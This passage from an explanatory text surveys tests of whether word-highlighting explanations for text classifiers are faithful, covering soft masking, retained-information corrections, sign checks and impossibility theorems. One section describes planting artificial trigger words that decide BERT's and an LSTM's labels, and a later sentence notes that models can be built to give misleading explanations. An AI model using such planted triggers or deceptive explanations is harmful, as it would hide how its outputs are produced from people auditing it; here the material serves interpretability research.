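4. Compare this with the distance that results from replacing every word with zeros.

The ratio in step 4 can exceed 1. In "not bad, fun", removing only "not" moves the probabilities by a distance of 0.55, while removing the whole text moves them by 0.39, so the ratio is 1.4.

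Soft masking uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. However, each random copy still has some words blanked out completely, so the copies may not be much more natural than those in an ordinary deletion test.

In January 2026, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* described a further flaw. A method that gives generally higher scores keeps more words, and a text with more words usually produces an output closer to the original. In the paper's test on a Llama model's answers to film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while four gradient-based methods kept between 18 and 21. Random scores also did better on sufficiency, with 0.132 compared with 0.086 to 0.089 for the gradient-based methods (higher is better in this version of the measure).

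The paper's correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average probability of keeping a word equals a fixed target π:

(1/m) · Σ s_i^α = π,

where m is the number of words and s_i is the score of word i. All methods then keep the same expected number of words. The test repeats this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and takes the area under the resulting curve.

The correction makes the amounts of highlighting equal, but the result still depends on the scale of the original scores. Suppose one method gives three words scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8, and another gives them half those scores. With a target average of 0.3, the lower scores stay at 0.45, 0.05 and 0.40, while the higher ones become 0.58, 0.00 and 0.32. Two highlights that would look identical after ordinary scaling for display can therefore get different results.

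With the correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency for both language models, as they should. Comprehensiveness remained a problem, because for one of the models random scores got 0.466 on short film reviews, higher than all eight explanation methods. The paper also reports that most methods did better than random only when the target was above about one half. This may be because the models need a lot of context to do the task at all, or because the methods rank the most important words in the wrong order, but the test cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

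### Planting a word that decides the label

All the tests so far infer which words the classifier used from how its output changes on altered texts. Bastings and colleagues instead train the classifier to rely on artificial words, as in their comparison of baselines, so they know in advance which words it uses. A rule that links such words to a label is a shortcut, because it works on the training data without requiring the classifier to understand the text.

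They plant three types of shortcut:

- **Single token.** One artificial word indicates the label, with a different word for each label.
- **Token in context.** The indicator word counts only if a second artificial word also appears in the text.
- **Ordered pair.** When two artificial words both appear in a text, the one that comes first indicates the label.

The two-word types resemble real faults. Film review classifiers can learn to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10", where neither number means much by itself.

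A program makes a training example by inserting the artificial words at random positions in a real text and setting the label according to the rule. These examples enlarge the training set by 20 per cent. For two-word shortcuts, the program also inserts one of the words alone into some ordinary texts without changing their labels, so the classifier cannot rely on a single word.

Bastings and colleagues then check that the classifier uses the shortcut. On test texts that all contain it, BERT was right at least 99.7 per cent of the time. A classifier trained only on the original data was right 50 per cent of the time on the same texts, which shows that nothing else in them predicts the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 points on average, so the classifier could still do its original task.

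The main measure is precision, the share of the planted words that a method ranks at the top. That means first place for a one-word shortcut and the first two places for a two-word shortcut. The table shows the results for film reviews. Where there was a choice of baseline or replacement, it shows the type that performed better.

| Network and method | Short: single | Short: context | Short: ordered | Long: single | Long: context | Long: ordered |
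|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient (L2 norm) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| BERT, gradient (mean) | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| LSTM, gradient (L2 norm) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
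| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The plain L2 norm of the gradient, which many researchers consider too crude, was almost perfect for BERT. For the LSTM, it found single words but only about half of the words in a pair. Gradient times input was unreliable for BERT and much better for the LSTM. A good result on one network is therefore weak evidence about another, and a good result on single words is weak evidence about pairs. For the LSTM on long reviews, gradient times input found every word in the single-word case but only 35 per cent of the words when context mattered.

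A precision of 0.5 for a pair often means that the method finds one word and misses the other. Bastings and colleagues therefore also report how far down the ranking a reader must go to find both. For the LSTM on toxic comments with an ordered pair, the L2 norm and the mean had similar precision (0.56 and 0.60), but a reader would have to look through 13 words on average with the L2 norm and 21 with the mean.

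Settings within one method can matter as much as the choice of method, so a claim that LIME or integrated gradients is faithful means little unless it includes the settings. For BERT, LIME's precision on short reviews with a context shortcut was 0.88 when it replaced words with the unknown token and 0.62 when it used the mask token. On long reviews with an ordered pair, its precision rose from 0.44 with 100 altered copies to 0.71 with 3,000. With the mask baseline and 100 steps, integrated gradients found the single planted word in 69 per cent of toxic comments when the target was the logit, but in only 27 per cent when the target was the probability.

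Bodria and colleagues object that results on invented shortcuts do not carry over to real data, since nobody would need an explanation if the right answer were already known. The objection is fair to the extent that real evidence is more varied than a planted word. The tests are also limited because the artificial words never occur in normal text and each result comes from a single training run. A failure is still informative, because if a method cannot find a word that decides the label on its own, a developer has no reason to trust it to find a subtler fault. Passing is weaker evidence, but it is relevant to someone who suspects that a classifier relies on a few particular words.

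### Whether the sign is right

A highlight shows the direction of a word's effect as well as its strength, but most of these tests use only the ranking of the words. Suppose a method gave "fun", "not" and "bad" scores of +3, +2 and +1. These scores rank the words in the same order as their Shapley values of +2, +1.5 and −0.5, so the two explanations would get identical comprehensiveness, sufficiency, deletion and insertion scores, even though the first would colour "bad" green and the second would colour it red. Soft masking does not solve this, because it requires scores between 0 and 1, and the Hellinger distance measures how far the probabilities moved but not in which direction.

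The planted shortcuts only partly test whether a method gives words the correct sign. Bastings and colleagues arrange the scores so that a positive number means support for the prediction. If a signed method wrongly gives a planted word a negative score, the word drops towards the bottom of the ranking and counts as a miss. The L2 norm has an advantage because it is unsigned and cannot make this mistake. The planted words always determine the label, so the test never checks whether a method can recognise evidence against the prediction. A researcher could test this by planting a word for one class in a text where stronger evidence points to the other.

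The sensitivity-n test does use signed numbers. It removes a set of n words and checks whether their scores add up to the change in the target score. For "bad" and "fun", the Shapley values add up to 1.5, but removing both words lowers the logit by 4, so they fail the test. Leave-one-out passes for every single word by definition but fails for "not" and "bad" together, because it counts their interaction twice.

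Edin and colleagues point out that sometimes no scores can pass a test that compares them with the effect of removing words. In "great, superb", either word alone gives the full logit of 4, so removing one changes nothing, but removing both lowers the logit by 4. To pass, each word would need a score of 0, and the two scores would also need to add up to 4. A failed test may therefore result from an interaction between words in the classifier rather than an error in the method.

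Atanasova and colleagues also tried to predict the classifier's confidence from the differences between a word's scores for different classes, which should be large when the prediction is confident. Sampled Shapley values, LIME and single-token replacement did best on this test, whereas gradient methods had done best when tokens were masked. This is not surprising, since the first three methods calculate their scores from changes in the model's confidence. Sun concludes that no single measure is enough for every task and kind of explanation.

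### When methods disagree

Different methods often give different highlights for the same prediction. When BERT classified one film review, the word "eastwood" scored highest under the L2 norm, lowest under gradient times input and LIME, and in the middle under integrated gradients. Bastings and colleagues note that a developer who suspected the classifier of relying on famous names could not tell whether this example supported the suspicion.

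Leave-one-out and the Shapley value give "bad" opposite signs because they measure different things about the same classifier, so disagreement alone does not show that any method is wrong. A developer can resolve the conflict by deciding which measurement matters; a vote between the methods would not help.

Agreement between methods can be equally misleading, because related methods share weaknesses. In all nine planted-shortcut tests, integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros had exactly the same precision for BERT as gradient times input, and neither did well. Their agreement therefore added little evidence that either was right.

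### A limit on what scores can reveal

Some of these difficulties would remain even if the scores were calculated perfectly. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, 2024) proves that, for a large family of methods, using the scores to infer how a model behaves near the input can be no better than random guessing.

The theorem has three main assumptions. The method must be complete, meaning that its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. It must also be linear, meaning that the explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations. Shapley values and integrated gradients meet both conditions. The third assumption is that the possible models include functions that bend sharply near the input while keeping the same overall change from the baseline. Neural networks can easily represent such functions,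 but linear models cannot.

Suppose a model's only input is t, the strength of the word "fun", from 0 for absent to 1 for fully present. One such model outputs 2t. Another rises to 3 at t = 0.8 and then falls to 2 at t = 1. Both outputs go from 0 to 2 overall, so a complete method must give "fun" a score of +2 for both models. But weakening the word slightly from t = 1 lowers the first model's output and raises the second's. Someone who sees only the score cannot tell which model produced it.

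A word is either present or absent, so people who use highlights seldom care about the effect of making a word slightly weaker. But interactions between words cause a similar problem even when whole words are deleted. The small classifier and the additive one both give "bad" a Shapley value of −0.5, although deleting the word lowers the small classifier's logit and raises the additive one's.

Some highlights may still be useful, because the theorem concerns what can happen across a range of models, and a particular trained classifier may behave more simply than the worst case. The theorem also does not apply to methods that are not complete, such as leave-one-out. Besides these accidental failures, someone can deliberately build a model whose explanations are misleading.

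Bilodeau and colleagues recommend starting from a precise question and querying the model repeatedly to answer it. For example, a moderator who wants to know whether the classifier would still label a comment abusive without a particular word can delete that word and run the classifier once more, without scoring the other words.
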